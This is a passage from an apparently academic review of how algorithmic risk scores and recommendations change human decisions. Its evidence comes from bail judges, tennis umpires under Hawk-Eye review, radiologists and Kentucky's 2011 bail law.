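which is 1 in this example. As a description of her motives, however, that penalty is often implausible. If nobody ever finds out about a needless detention, she has little reason to fear being blamed for one, whatever the algorithm recommended. When judges become more lenient after lenient advice, cover is usually the more natural explanation. Private regret could still produce a Delta_I, but the judge would have to regret an error that she can never confirm.

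The two explanations also differ in how the judge feels about receiving advice. Suppose she puts a defendant's risk at 0.30, and advice to release doesn't change that estimate. Without advice, she would detain him at an expected cost of 0.7. With cover of 1.5, she releases him at a felt cost of 0.3 × 1.5, or 0.45. With a penalty (Delta_I) of 1 instead, she also releases him, but at a felt cost of 0.3 × 3, or 0.9. A judge with cover would be glad of the advice here, but a judge with a penalty would prefer not to have seen it.

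Experiments on responsibility give more direct evidence that following advice protects people from blame than that rejecting it exposes them to extra punishment. In Bartling and Fischbacher's *Shifting the Blame* (2012), participants could choose a fair or an unfair division of money or delegate the choice to someone else. Other participants could then punish them. Those who delegated were held less responsible for an unfair choice and punished less, and Bartling and Fischbacher conclude that avoiding blame can be a strong motive for delegating. A judge who follows an algorithm gives up less control than these participants did, since she still makes the decision and signs the order. Participants also delegated to a person, whom others could punish too, and people may be less willing to let a judge shift blame to software.

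Harvey and Fischer found a related pattern among people who took advice but made the decision themselves. Experienced participants took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements. Harvey and Fischer interpret this as sharing responsibility when an error would be serious. Loss aversion of the kind in Proposition 11 would not obviously produce this pattern, because doubling both c_I and c_II leaves every threshold unchanged. However, using advice takes effort, so people who only wanted to be accurate might also use more of it when more was at stake.

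The table compares the thresholds from these examples, with c_I = 1 and c_II = 3.

| Source of the effect | Threshold after advice to detain | Threshold after advice to release |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Loss aversion, lambda = 2 | 0.143 | 0.40 |
| Blame for missed danger, Delta_II = 2 | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| Flat cost, d = 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| Cover for missed danger, k = 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

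A study that measured only the threshold after advice to release could not distinguish loss aversion from cover. Measuring the threshold after a warning as well would help, but a judge might expect both blame for ignoring a warning and cover for following advice to release. That judge's thresholds would be 0.167 after a warning and 0.40 after advice to release, close to those of a loss-averse judge. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to change something else, such as whether anyone else could see the recommendation.

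### Tennis umpires under electronic review

Professional tennis lets researchers study how people change their decisions when a machine may expose their errors. In 2006, tournaments began letting players challenge line calls using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. If the reconstruction differs from the officials' call, the call changes and the stadium screen shows everyone the mistake. The officials make their original call without seeing Hawk-Eye's result, so it can't help them judge that ball.

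Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, compared 109 men's singles tennis matches played before players could challenge calls with 589 played afterwards. Hawk-Eye also recorded where balls landed in the earlier matches, so the researchers could identify mistakes in both periods. Unlike in research on bail, they could observe errors of both kinds, and officials had little private information that could justify a call different from Hawk-Eye's.

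Hawk-Eye review created a new difference between the two kinds of mistaken line call in tennis. If officials mistakenly call a ball "in" during a rally and Hawk-Eye shows that it was out, the correction settles the point. If they mistakenly call it "out", the call stops play, so the chair umpire must decide whether to replay the point or award it to a player, which can cause another argument. An official who wants to avoid that argument has a reason to call close balls in.

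The officials' calls shifted in that direction. For balls that landed out by less than 20 millimetres, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25 per cent. For balls that landed in by the same margin, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points, though this estimate is too imprecise on its own to rule out no change. In the main test, the researchers compared the change just outside the line with the average change in the first 40 millimetres inside it, and found a difference of 14.5 points (p = 0.034). When they used only tournaments observed both with and without review, the difference was 10.2 points and no longer statistically significant.

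Knowing that Hawk-Eye could correct them did not seem to make officials careless. When balls landed within 100 millimetres of the line, officials' overall error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower under review, although this difference could be due to chance. On the closest serves, however, their error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

An earlier version of the paper, *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes*, used a model of umpires with limited attention to estimate that they cared 37 per cent more about mistaken "out" calls under review. An umpire who had previously cared equally about mistaken "in" and "out" calls would now call a ball out only when he was at least 58 per cent sure, since 1.37/2.37 is about 0.58. The later version omits this estimate, and according to it the study's design cannot separate the possible mechanisms. The study therefore measures a change in calls, and a change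 in how much umpires cared about each error is one plausible explanation.

Officials may instead have learned from public corrections to allow for their tendency to call close balls out, which would be a change in belief rather than preference. Almog and colleagues link that tendency to research on how people perceive moving objects. Before review was introduced, officials called "in" only 42.8 per cent of balls within 20 millimetres of the line, compared with 49.0 per cent afterwards. A leading official told the researchers that umpires had received no instruction to make more "in" calls, which makes a change in policy less likely but does not rule out learning.

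Evidence from within matches also fits both explanations. After Hawk-Eye reversed a mistaken "out" call, officials called more of the later close balls in, and after it reversed a mistaken "in" call, they called fewer in. The response to each additional reversal was 8.9 points larger for mistaken "out" calls. This could mean that those reversals were more unpleasant, or that officials had been making that mistake more often.

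Players' challenges corrected 33.8 per cent of mistaken "in" calls within 100 millimetres of the line and only 21.6 per cent of mistaken "out" calls. An official who cared only about the chance of a public reversal would therefore have had reason to call "out" more often. Officials instead shifted towards "in", which makes more sense if having an "out" call reversed was worse for them than having an "in" call reversed.

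Whether the shift was harmful depends on how the organisers value the two errors, as it does for the designer in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. Almog and colleagues calculate that the changes in officials' behaviour reduced the benefit of introducing Hawk-Eye if an uncorrected mistaken "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a mistaken "out" call, but increased it if the two are equally bad.

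Major League Baseball introduced a similar challenge system for balls and strikes in 2026. According to Almog and colleagues, *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (2026) found that umpires briefly adjusted their close calls after a reversal. The rules of review alone can't easily explain such a brief change, since they are the same before and after a reversal. The umpire may feel embarrassed for a short time, or may soon forget the correction.

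Hawk-Eye review differs from algorithmic advice in two ways. First, a tennis official does not know which call Hawk-Eye will support, so review changes the consequences of an error on every close ball. A recommendation changes them in one case, and in a known direction. Second, Hawk-Eye is almost always right, with an average error that its makers put at 3.6 millimetres. An official therefore cannot plausibly blame the machine for a reversal, whereas a judge can reasonably argue that a risk score was wrong. In Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024), Almog suggests that bail judges might release fewer people if an algorithm could overrule them for releasing someone too dangerous. This prediction is based on the tennis results rather than on evidence about judges.

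### Changed preferences or changed stakes

McLaughlin and Spiess describe recommendations as changing what decision-makers prefer. When the effect comes from fear of blame, an economist could object that preferences stay the same and only the stakes change. Judge Brown has always disliked bad headlines. Once a recommendation to detain is on file, releasing the defendant could lead to a worse headline, so Brown becomes more reluctant to do it, much as he would if he were threatened with a fine. On this view, "the defendant offends" and "the defendant offends after the judge ignored a warning" are different outcomes, and a table of losses that treats them as one is incomplete.

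Loss aversion is harder to explain in this way. Suppose that only the judge sees the recommendation and no record of it is kept. Releasing the defendant then has the same consequences for him, the public and the judge's career as it would without the recommendation. If her threshold still moves, and her belief about the defendant has not changed, the recommendation has changed how she values those consequences. Regret is less clear, because it is a real consequence for the judge but exists only because she compares her decision with the advice.

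The model predicts the same decision whether the penalty comes from blame or loss aversion. A Delta_II of 2 gives a threshold of 1/6 in both cases. But the source affects what a designer can do about the penalty, because keeping the recommendation confidential might remove blame but would not change loss aversion. The source also affects whether the penalty should count as a harm. When McLaughlin and Spiess derive the penalties from loss aversion, they assume that the loss a judge perceives while deciding can differ from the loss that matters for welfare. That assumption is easier to accept for a passing bias than for blame that could end a judge's career.

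Changed stakes can also push people away from a recommendation. Almog and colleagues cite experiments by David Almog in which people disregarded AI recommendations because they cared how others saw them, even when no money depended on it. In another of his experiments, workers used AI less, and performed worse, when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. If a judge's colleagues think less of her for relying on an algorithm, we can treat that as a flat penalty for following its advice. A penalty of 0.5 for following advice to detain would raise her threshold from 0.25 to 0.375, making her less likely to detain. By contrast, loss aversion measured from the recommended action can only move the threshold in the direction of the advice.

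## Telling a changed preference from a changed belief

If judges follow an algorithm more often than they used to, they may be afraid of going against it, or they may have learned something from it. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which 83 law students chose sentences for imaginary defendants. When the students saw a risk assessment, they gave the high-risk defendant a longer sentence and the low-risk defendant a shorter one. Their sentences alone don't show whether they started to care more about risk or only changed their estimates of it.

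### Identical decisions from different causes

Suppose that advice to detain doubles the odds that Judge Adams gives to misconduct. Judge Brown's estimate stays the same, but he adds a penalty of 3 to the cost of a mistaken release. With the usual costs of 1 for a mistaken detention and 3 for a mistaken release, Adams's threshold for detention remains 0.25 and Brown's falls to 1/7, or about 0.143.

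| Both judges' estimate before the advice | Adams's estimate after it | Adams's decision | Brown's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.18 | release | release |
| 0.14 | 0.246 | release | release |
| 0.15 | 0.26 | detain | detain |
| 0.20 | 0.33 | detain | detain |
| 0.30 | 0.46 | detain | detain |

They make the same decision at every other starting estimate too. In general, advice to detain that multiplies the odds by L has the same effect on decisions as a penalty of

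Delta_II = (L − 1) × c_II

This is the formula for the loss-aversion penalty, with L in place of lambda. The two also match when the advice is to release. If that advice halves the odds, Adams will release anyone whose risk she originally put at 0.40 or less, just as a judge with a lambda of 2 would. A researcher who knew both judges' original estimates and all their decisions couldn't tell learning from loss aversion.

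In principle, data on whether released defendants offend could help a researcher tell a changed preference from a changed belief. If both judges' final estimates are accurate, about 25 per cent of the riskiest defendants Adams releases against advice will offend, compared with about 14 per cent of Brown's. But the researcher would have to know which releases were close calls, and court records don't show this.

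People might also follow scores more often for other reasons. One possible reason is what psychologists call anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to a number or answer they have already seen. A judge who would have estimated a risk of 0.20 might say 0.30 after seeing a score of 0.40, even if she already knew everything behind the score. Or she might put less effort into the case, like the judge in the earlier example who stopped investigating once she had a recommendation. In both cases her belief changes, but not because she has made good use of new information.

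People can also learn from somebody's choice to give the advice. Craig McKenzie, Michael Liersch and Stacey Finkelstein studied this in 2006 using defaults, the options that apply to people who make no choice. In experiments about organ donation and retirement saving, people took the default as a sign of what the policymaker recommended. This was a reasonable inference, because when participants played the policymaker, their own attitudes affected which default they chose.

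A judge might reason in the same way about a county's recommendations. She might conclude that local officials know something about defendants with a score of 4, and raise her estimate of the risk. Or she might conclude that the county considers a missed danger five times as bad as a needless detention, and adopt that view herself. Her threshold would then fall to 1/6 even if she had no fear of deviating from the recommendation. To check whether a lower threshold came from a deviation penalty or from a new view of the two errors, a researcher could look at cases without a recommendation, where the penalty would disappear but the new view would remain.

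Limited attention could also explain a change in decisions. Tamer Boyacı, Caner Canyakmaz and Francis de Véricourt built a model in which careful thought takes effort and people choose how much of it to do. In their model, machine input always makes decisions more accurate overall, but it can make one kind of error more common.

Suppose a judge has no time to read files and knows only that 20 of every 100 defendants are dangerous. She detains defendants only when their risk is above 0.25, so she releases everyone. An algorithm then flags 20 of the 100, 12 of whom are dangerous, and she detains those 20 and releases the rest. Needless detentions rise from zero to 8, although her preferences haven't changed. Her threshold implies that she considers releasing a dangerous defendant three times as bad as a needless detention, and by that measure the weighted total of her errors falls from 60 to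 32.

Attention to a score may also depend on its value. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. A strong response to high scores could therefore come from selective attention as well as from a penalty that grows with the score.

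### Changing only the recommendation

Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the score the same and changing only the recommendation. If a judge already knows the score and the rule behind the advice, any change in her decisions must come from something other than new information about the defendant.

Albright uses this reasoning to make two competing predictions for Kentucky, where judges could see risk levels before the state added recommendations. If recommendations affect only judges' predictions, adding them should make no difference to bail decisions. If they make visible mistakes less damaging to judges, judges should become more lenient towards lower-risk defendants, and Albright found that they did. The Dane County trial that Ben-Michael and colleagues describe can't provide this test because the judge received the scores and the recommendation together.

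Cases in which only the recommendation changed are hard to find. Albright cites a study by Hausman of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by 50 per cent after the agency stopped recommending release. The agency changed its algorithm's predictions at the same time, so Hausman could not isolate the effect of the recommendations. She also cites Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who found that mistakes in calculating the sentence recommended by sentencing guidelines affected the sentence the judge gave. The mistakes did not change the facts of the case, but a judge who didn't notice the mistake could have taken the recommendation as evidence of how serious the case was.

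Even with the score fixed, a changed decision may reflect a changed belief rather than a changed preference. A judge who used to ignore the score may start looking at it when a recommendation arrives, and so learn from information she already had. She may also take the recommendation as a statement of the county's priorities. An experimenter could address the attention problem by having participants report the score before they see the recommendation, but participants could still draw conclusions about priorities from the recommendation.

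### Asking for a probability as well as a decision

Researchers can also measure belief directly. They ask people how likely a bad outcome is and what they would do, then find the probability at which people switch from one action to the other. If that probability changes when people see advice, their threshold has moved.

Asking people about risk makes them think about risk, so Green and Chen asked some people for probabilities and others for decisions. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and analysed results from 2,140 of them. About half considered whether to release defendants before trial, and the rest considered government loans for home improvements. The loan programme was meant to help people on low incomes, so participants had to weigh the risk of default against that aim.

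Within each setting, Green and Chen randomly chose who would see a risk score. They also randomly assigned three quarters of participants to make decisions about 30 people each, and one quarter to estimate the risk for 40 people each. The scores were percentages in steps of 10 and came with no recommended action. To estimate what the decision-makers believed about a particular defendant or applicant, Green and Chen averaged the other group's estimates, matching decision-makers who had seen the score with estimators who had also seen it.

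Scores made participants' risk estimates more accurate in both settings, but they also changed how decisions depended on estimated risk. In the bail setting, the score made participants more sensitive to risk. It lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with an estimated risk of 30 per cent and raised it by 8.7 points for one at 60 per cent. In the loan setting, participants became more cautious at all levels of estimated risk. The chance of rejecting an applicant with an estimated risk of 30 per cent rose from 8.7 to 18.8 per cent.

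Green and Chen's fitted equations also allow a rough calculation of the thresholds, taken as the estimated risk at which either decision is equally likely:

| Setting | Threshold without a score | Threshold with a score |
|---|---|---|
| Bail | 46% | 45% |
| Loans | 69% | 52% |

The loan thresholds are less certain than they look, because both lie above nearly all the data. With the score, 97.3 per cent of the risk estimates for loan applicants were at or below 46 per cent.

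Green and Chen used simulations to separate the change in decision-making from the improvement in predictions. In the bail setting, the change in decision-making lowered detention overall but widened the gap between Black and white defendants from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. In the loan setting, it raised the rejection rate from 14.9 to 23.2 per cent, cancelling out the extra loans that better predictions would have produced. Participants did not seem to notice these changes, and those who saw a score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who didn't.

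The bail results fit the version of McLaughlin and Spiess's model in which people read a recommendation into the score. If a low score seems like advice to release and a high one like advice to detain, penalties on both errors would make decisions depend more strongly on risk. But the results could also arise without any penalty, because participants disagreed widely about the same person and a score may have brought their estimates closer together. Suppose everyone detains when they estimate the risk at above 45 per cent, and their estimates for one person follow a bell curve with an average of 60 per cent. About 75 per cent of participants will detain if the standard deviation is 22 points, and about 84 per cent will if it falls to 15. When the average is 30 per cent, the same narrowing reduces detention from about 25 to 16 per cent. Green and Chen report that their data rule out a related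 explanation, that scores merely made participants more confident in their estimates.

The loan results are harder to explain with a deviation penalty. The score lowered the estimated risk for 92.3 per cent of applicants, and the average estimate fell from 38.5 to 24.3 per cent. If participants had read these reassuring scores as advice to approve the loan, a penalty for going against that advice should have made them less cautious. More likely, seeing a number for the risk of default drew their attention to that risk and away from the purpose of the programme, unless they took even a score of 20 or 30 per cent as a warning.

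Using other people's estimates is also a problem because only the participants who estimated risk could earn a bonus for accuracy, so those who made decisions may have paid less attention to the score. Decision-makers did make some use of it, since rejections fell more for applicants whose estimated risk fell more. But the actual rejection rate hardly changed, at 22.1 per cent without the score and 23.1 per cent with it, which is roughly what would happen if they had ignored it. If they used the score only partly, Green and Chen's method overstates how much their beliefs and threshold changed.

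Asking the same person for both a decision and a probability estimate avoids this problem. But a judge who detains a defendant out of fear may then report a high probability to justify the decision, which makes a change in the judge's threshold for detention look like a change in belief. Paying for accurate estimates would make judges less likely to do this.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

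Researchers can also ask people to decide before they see the advice, and then let them revise their decision. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists at Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and reported which of 33 possible findings were present. An AI tool showed its confidence in each finding, and added a red triangle if that was at least 60 per cent. Eleven radiologists saw this from the start, while the other eight had to record their own diagnoses first.

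Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start agreed with it in 91 per cent of judgements, compared with 89 per cent for those who answered first. The difference was larger for flagged findings, which they reported 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent, because most findings were absent and easy to agree on. They also followed the AI more often when it was wrong. Among findings on which experts usually agree, their accuracy was 62 per cent when the AI was wrong, compared with 66 per cent for those who answered first. When the AI was right, the figures were 96 and 94 per cent.

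The red triangle appears when the AI's confidence reaches 60 per cent, so comparing cases just below and just above that threshold gives a rough test of changing the recommendation while the score stays almost the same. At the threshold, the chance of reporting a finding jumped by an estimated 24 percentage points among radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start, and by 11 points among those who gave an initial answer before seeing it.

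The triangle probably did not cause the whole jump in either group. The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's output, and only 47 of those changes added a finding the AI had flagged. Unless those changes were concentrated near the cutoff, most of the 11-point jump must already have been in their first answers. The 13-point difference between the groups is therefore a better estimate of the triangle's effect.

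That effect could still come from a changed belief. The instructions warned the radiologists that the AI's confidence might not match the true frequency of a finding, so they could have inferred from the triangle how its designers interpreted a confidence of 60 per cent. Fogliato and colleagues asked for a likelihood as well as a diagnosis, but about three quarters of the likelihoods were zero, which was also the default answer. Some radiologists may have been certain that the finding was absent, while others may have left the slider alone to save time. We can't reliably estimate anyone's threshold from these answers.

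Fear of missing something serious seems an unlikely explanation. For findings that needed immediate care, radiologists in the two groups reported flagged findings at almost the same rate, 67 and 65 per cent. For less serious findings, the rates were 76 and 65 per cent. If the radiologists had been afraid to ignore a warning, the difference should have been larger for the dangerous findings. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists worked harder on those and relied less on the triangle. But the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the main results. The radiologists also knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers, so they had little reason to fear blame. Looking at the AI first didn't clearly save effort overall either, since both groups spent an average of about 190 seconds on each image.

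Having people answer before they see the AI's advice does not give a neutral measure of what they would do without it. Once a radiologist has recorded a diagnosis, changing it means admitting a mistake. Fogliato and colleagues cite research by Kirkebøen and colleagues that links reversed decisions to greater regret. The first answer may also become a reference point that competes with the AI's. If people rarely revise their answers, it could then be because they are reluctant to depart from their own judgement, rather than because the advice doesn't influence them.

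### Changing who sees the recommendation

A researcher could test for blame by varying whether a supervisor sees the recommendation. The supervisor would always see each participant's decision and its outcome, so all participants would face the same scrutiny for mistakes, but only those whose supervisor saw the recommendation could get into trouble for ignoring it. In the earlier example of blame, hiding the recommendation would raise the threshold after advice to detain from 1/6 back to 0.25.

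This test would miss penalties that people impose on themselves, such as private regret. It could also affect how carefully people work, because someone who expects to explain a disagreement with the algorithm may study the case more closely. Combining it with questions about probability would help to separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Does the stated probability change? | Does the threshold change? | Does hiding the recommendation from the supervisor reduce the effect? |
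|---|---|---|---|
| New information | Yes | No | No |
| Anchoring on the score | Yes | No | No |
| Saved effort | Usually | No | Possibly |
| Fear of blame | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loss aversion or private regret | No | Yes | No |
| Adopting the designer's priorities | No | Yes | No |

The table assumes that people report their beliefs honestly and that only one explanation applies. It has the same answers for loss aversion and adopted priorities, so the researcher would also need cases without a recommendation to tell them apart. Participants in an experiment can also only be threatened with mild blame, so a judge who fears losing an election might show an effect even if online participants did not.

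### When the trial itself changes the judge

All these comparisons become less reliable if taking part in a trial changes how a judge uses advice. In the Dane County trial, one judge saw the algorithm's output only in even-numbered cases. The standard analysis assumes that seeing it in one case does not affect the judge's decision in another. Raji and Liu (2025) question this assumption in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. People like to be consistent, so a judge who receives a score in only half of her cases may pay little attention to it in any of them.

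Raji and Liu model a judge's responsiveness, which is the chance that she follows the algorithm when she would otherwise have decided differently. They consider three ways in which the design of a trial could affect it:

- **Exposure.** The judge becomes more responsive as she sees the algorithm's output in a larger share of her cases.
- **Capacity.** She becomes less responsive as she receives more high-risk warnings, because she can act on only so many.
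- **Trust.** She becomes less responsive as she sees the algorithm make more mistakes.

Suppose that following every recommendation would raise a judge's detention rate by 30 percentage points, and that her responsiveness, the fraction of that change she makes, is 0.2 plus 0.6 times the share of cases with a score. If she sees a score in half her cases, her responsiveness is 0.5 and the measured effect of the score is 15 points. If one judge sees a score in every case and an otherwise identical judge never sees one, the first judge's responsiveness is 0.8 and the measured effect is 24 points. A court that used the first result to forecast the effect of full adoption would underestimate the change.

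Limited capacity can reverse the error. Suppose a judge's responsiveness is 0.8 minus 0.6 times the share of all her cases with a high-risk warning, and the algorithm rates half of defendants as high risk. If she sees scores in half her cases, she gets a warning in a quarter of them, so her responsiveness is 0.65 and the measured effect is 19.5 points. If she sees scores in every case, her responsiveness falls to 0.5 and the effect to 15 points.

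A judge may lose trust in lenient advice faster than in equally accurate cautious advice, because she learns of mistaken releases but not of needless detentions. A researcher could mistake the judge's resulting caution for a fear of blame.

Raji and Liu used their models and the Dane County data to simulate how judges would have behaved under other designs. Changing how often each simulated judge saw a score altered the score's estimated effect on decisions by up to ten times for non-white women, but changed it little for white men. These figures depend on assumed behaviour, so they show how large the problem could be rather than how large it was in Dane County.

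Imai and colleagues checked for effects between cases in Dane County and found no significant evidence of them. Raji and Liu argue that this check would have missed the kind of effect they describe. Imai and colleagues tested for effects of the order in which cases arrived, but in the exposure model the effect depends on the overall share of cases with a score, which reordering does not change.

The suggested remedy is to randomise judges as well as cases, so that some judges see scores much more often than others. This needs many judges, because with only two, a difference in strictness could look like an effect of the algorithm.

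## Evidence from the courts

In 2011, Kentucky gave its bail judges a new recommendation but kept the risk score behind it the same. This is close to the ideal test, in which only the advice changes. Albright used this change and data on more than 130,000 cases to estimate how recommendations affect judges' decisions.

### How Kentucky's judges set bail

Kentucky's judges usually set bail by phone. Within 24 hours of a booking, an officer from the state's pretrial services agency told the judge about the defendant and the alleged offence, and the judge decided in a few minutes. The defendant was not on the call, and no prosecutor had reviewed the charge. The judge mainly had to choose between requiring money for release, which was the safe action, and releasing the defendant without it, which was the risky one. Kentucky bans commercial bail bonds, so defendants who couldn't raise the money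 couldn't pay a bondsman to post it for them.

From 18 March 2011 to 30 June 2013, officers calculated risk with the same twelve yes-or-no questions. Each answer could add points, such as 7 for a pending case and 1 for a prior felony conviction. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges heard the level but not the number. A man with a job and a settled address who had a pending case (7 points), an earlier failure to appear in court (2), prior misdemeanour convictions (2) and a history of drug abuse (2) would score 13, and the judge would hear "moderate". If he also had a prior felony conviction, he would score 14, and the judge would hear "high".

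To reduce the number of people in jail, the state legislature passed House Bill 463, which took effect on 8 June 2011. The law recommended release without money bail for every defendant at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

About 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk. Before the law, judges had released defendants without money bail in only 32 per cent of all cases, and in 31 per cent of those at low or moderate risk. To match this practice, the legislature would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4. It set the cutoff at 14, which asked judges to accept much more risk.

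### What each theory predicts

Albright's model of the judge's decision differs slightly from the one used so far. Money bail does not always lead to jail, so let s be the chance that a defendant stays in jail because of it, and c_d the cost to the judge's reputation of jailing someone. Nobody can check whether a detention was necessary, so c_d applies to every detention. As before, p is the chance of misconduct and c_II the cost of a missed danger. The judge releases the defendant without money bail when

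p × c_II ≤ s × c_d

so her threshold is s × c_d / c_II. If s is 0.5, c_d is 1 and c_II is 3, the threshold is about 0.17. A defendant with a 20 per cent risk would have to post money.

Suppose first that a recommendation can affect only the judge's belief about the defendant. The new advice follows directly from a risk level she already knows, so she learns nothing about the defendant from it. Her estimate stays at 0.20, and she still requires money.

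Now suppose that the advice protects the judge from blame, because she can say that she followed the legislature's recommendation if the defendant commits a crime. If this lowers c_II from 3 to 2, the threshold rises to 0.25, and she releases the same defendant without money bail. Neither theory predicts a change for high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation, so Albright could use them as a comparison group.

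### Before and after the law

Albright's first method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group that received the advice. For example, if lenient bail rose from 31 to 48 per cent among lower-risk defendants and from 15 to 16 per cent among high-risk ones, the estimated effect would be 17 − 1, or 16 percentage points. This removes the effect of anything that made judges more lenient towards both groups by the same amount.

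The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences. This could have changed the mix of defendants before the judges, so Albright excluded those offences from the analysis.

She puts the increase in lenient bail at about 15 percentage points, although her regression table has estimates of 16 to 17. The earlier rate was 31 per cent, so this is a rise of about half. Leniency increased at every score from 0 to 13. For defendants who scored 0, it rose by 14.8 points from 60 per cent, and for those who scored 13, by 10.1 points from 18 per cent. There was no similar increase among high-risk defendants. This is also evidence against the possibility that judges took the lack of a recommendation as a warning and became stricter with them.

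The method assumes that without the law, leniency would have changed by the same amount in both groups. The data allow only a short check of this assumption, because the state changed its scoring formula in March 2011, less than three months before the law took effect. Leniency moved in parallel in the two groups during that time. It then jumped when the recommendations began, which a gradual trend would not easily explain.

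### Defendants on either side of the cutoff

Albright's second method compares defendants just below the cutoff for high risk with those just above it. After the law, those just below were 12.7 percentage points more likely to receive lenient bail than those just above. The rate for defendants who scored 14 was 16 per cent.

The two groups of defendants differed in more than the recommendation. Judges also heard "moderate" for one group and "high" for the other, and about 60 per cent of defendants just above the cutoff had prior felony convictions, compared with about 40 per cent just below it. But these differences existed before the law too, when the gap in lenient bail was 6.5 points. Albright subtracted that gap from the later one, a method called difference-in-discontinuities, and attributed the remaining 6.2 points to the recommendation, an increase of about 40 per cent on the rate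 of 16 per cent.

### Had judges already used the risk level?

House Bill 463 also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. If some judges had ignored it before, the law gave them new information as well as new advice, so part of the increase could reflect changed beliefs about defendants.

Albright looked at the cutoff between low and moderate risk to find out how often judges had used the risk levels. Defendants on both sides of the cutoff received the same advice, so any gap in judges' decisions there should come from the label.

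| Cutoff | Gap in lenient bail before the law | Gap after the law | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low and moderate risk (5 and 6) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Moderate and high risk (13 and 14) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

If judges considered the level in every case after the law, the smaller gap before it suggests that they had already done so in about 80 per cent of cases (7.9/9.9). The 6.2 points at the higher cutoff would then include a fifth of the label's effect. That effect could be at most 8.1 points (6.5/0.8), so the label accounts for no more than 1.6 of the 6.2 points. This leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation, an increase of roughly 30 to 40 per cent.

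The 80 per cent figure is uncertain because the 2.0-point difference behind it is not statistically significant and because Albright had to assume that judges used the levels equally often at both cutoffs. If judges used the levels in only half of cases, the label effect at the higher cutoff could have been as large as 6.5/0.5, or 13 points. Half of that is 6.5 points, enough to explain the whole increase. By this calculation, Albright's lower bound stays above zero only if judges used the levels in more than about 51 per cent of cases.

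Her other check does not depend on this estimate. She looked at people arrested for misdemeanours who scored 0, about 7 per cent of all cases. They had no earlier convictions, missed court dates or pending cases, so judges hardly needed the label or the recommendation to see that they were low risk. Even so, lenient bail increased by about 15 percentage points, from 66 per cent. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the recommendation changed more than judges' beliefs.

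The risk label also affected bail decisions. After the law, defendants just below the cutoff for moderate risk were 9.9 percentage points more likely to receive lenient bail than those just above it, although the recommendation was the same for both groups. Kentucky's judges seem to have responded to both the risk label and the legislature's recommendation.

### Was it fear of blame?

Albright observed judges' decisions but not how much blame they expected for a mistake. The results fit the explanation that the recommendation protected judges from blame, but judges could also become more lenient for other reasons.

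One is that the advice was part of state law. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) call release without money bail the statute's "presumptive default" for low- and moderate-risk defendants. A judge might follow the advice because she thinks the legislature should decide how much risk the public accepts. Her threshold would then rise even if nobody would blame her for a mistake. Or she might dislike having to give a reason for each override. A reason takes only a few words, but she may make many of these decisions. In the model, a fixed burden for each departure from lenient advice also raises the threshold.

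Albright reports several anecdotes about blame. Court observers in New York heard judges say they were releasing people only because the law forced them to, which suggests they wanted protection from blame. In Milwaukee, a defendant given low bail went on to commit a lethal crime, and the district attorney faced calls for removal, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. A school therapist worried about liability for letting a student go after an algorithm had rated the student as high risk. These anecdotes show that people think about blame this way, but not how often it changes a decision.

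Elections provide more systematic evidence. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards. Pretrial misconduct changed little. This would be expected if voters punish judges for ignoring a warning. But an election could also make every mistaken release do more damage to a judge, with or without a warning. If c_II rises from 3 to 5, the threshold in the main model falls from 0.25 to 0.17 without any deviation penalty. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know whether the judges became equally strict towards similar defendants who had no recommendation against them.

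In an earlier abstract, Albright wrote that recommendations made visible mistakes less costly by giving judges "reputational cover". In a more recent one, Albright wrote only that the results are consistent with a change in the cost of certain decisions, and that algorithms can work "through preferences as well as predictions". The broader claim fits the evidence better, since a judge who adopts the legislature's priorities also decides differently without needing cover. In December 2025, Albright (2025) listed the paper as "revise and resubmit" at *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*, meaning the journal had asked for changes but had not yet accepted it.

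### Different effects for Black and white defendants

In a 2024 draft of the paper, Albright also compared the effect of the recommendation on Black and white defendants. Before the law, judges had given lenient bail to low- and moderate-risk defendants in both groups at similar rates. The recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants, a statistically significant difference.

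Black defendants had higher average scores, so they would have received lenient bail less often than white defendants even if judges had followed every recommendation. In slides based on an older draft, Albright calculates that this gap would have been 3.3 percentage points. The actual gap after the law was 9.3 points, with 36.7 per cent of Black defendants and 46 per cent of white defendants receiving lenient bail.

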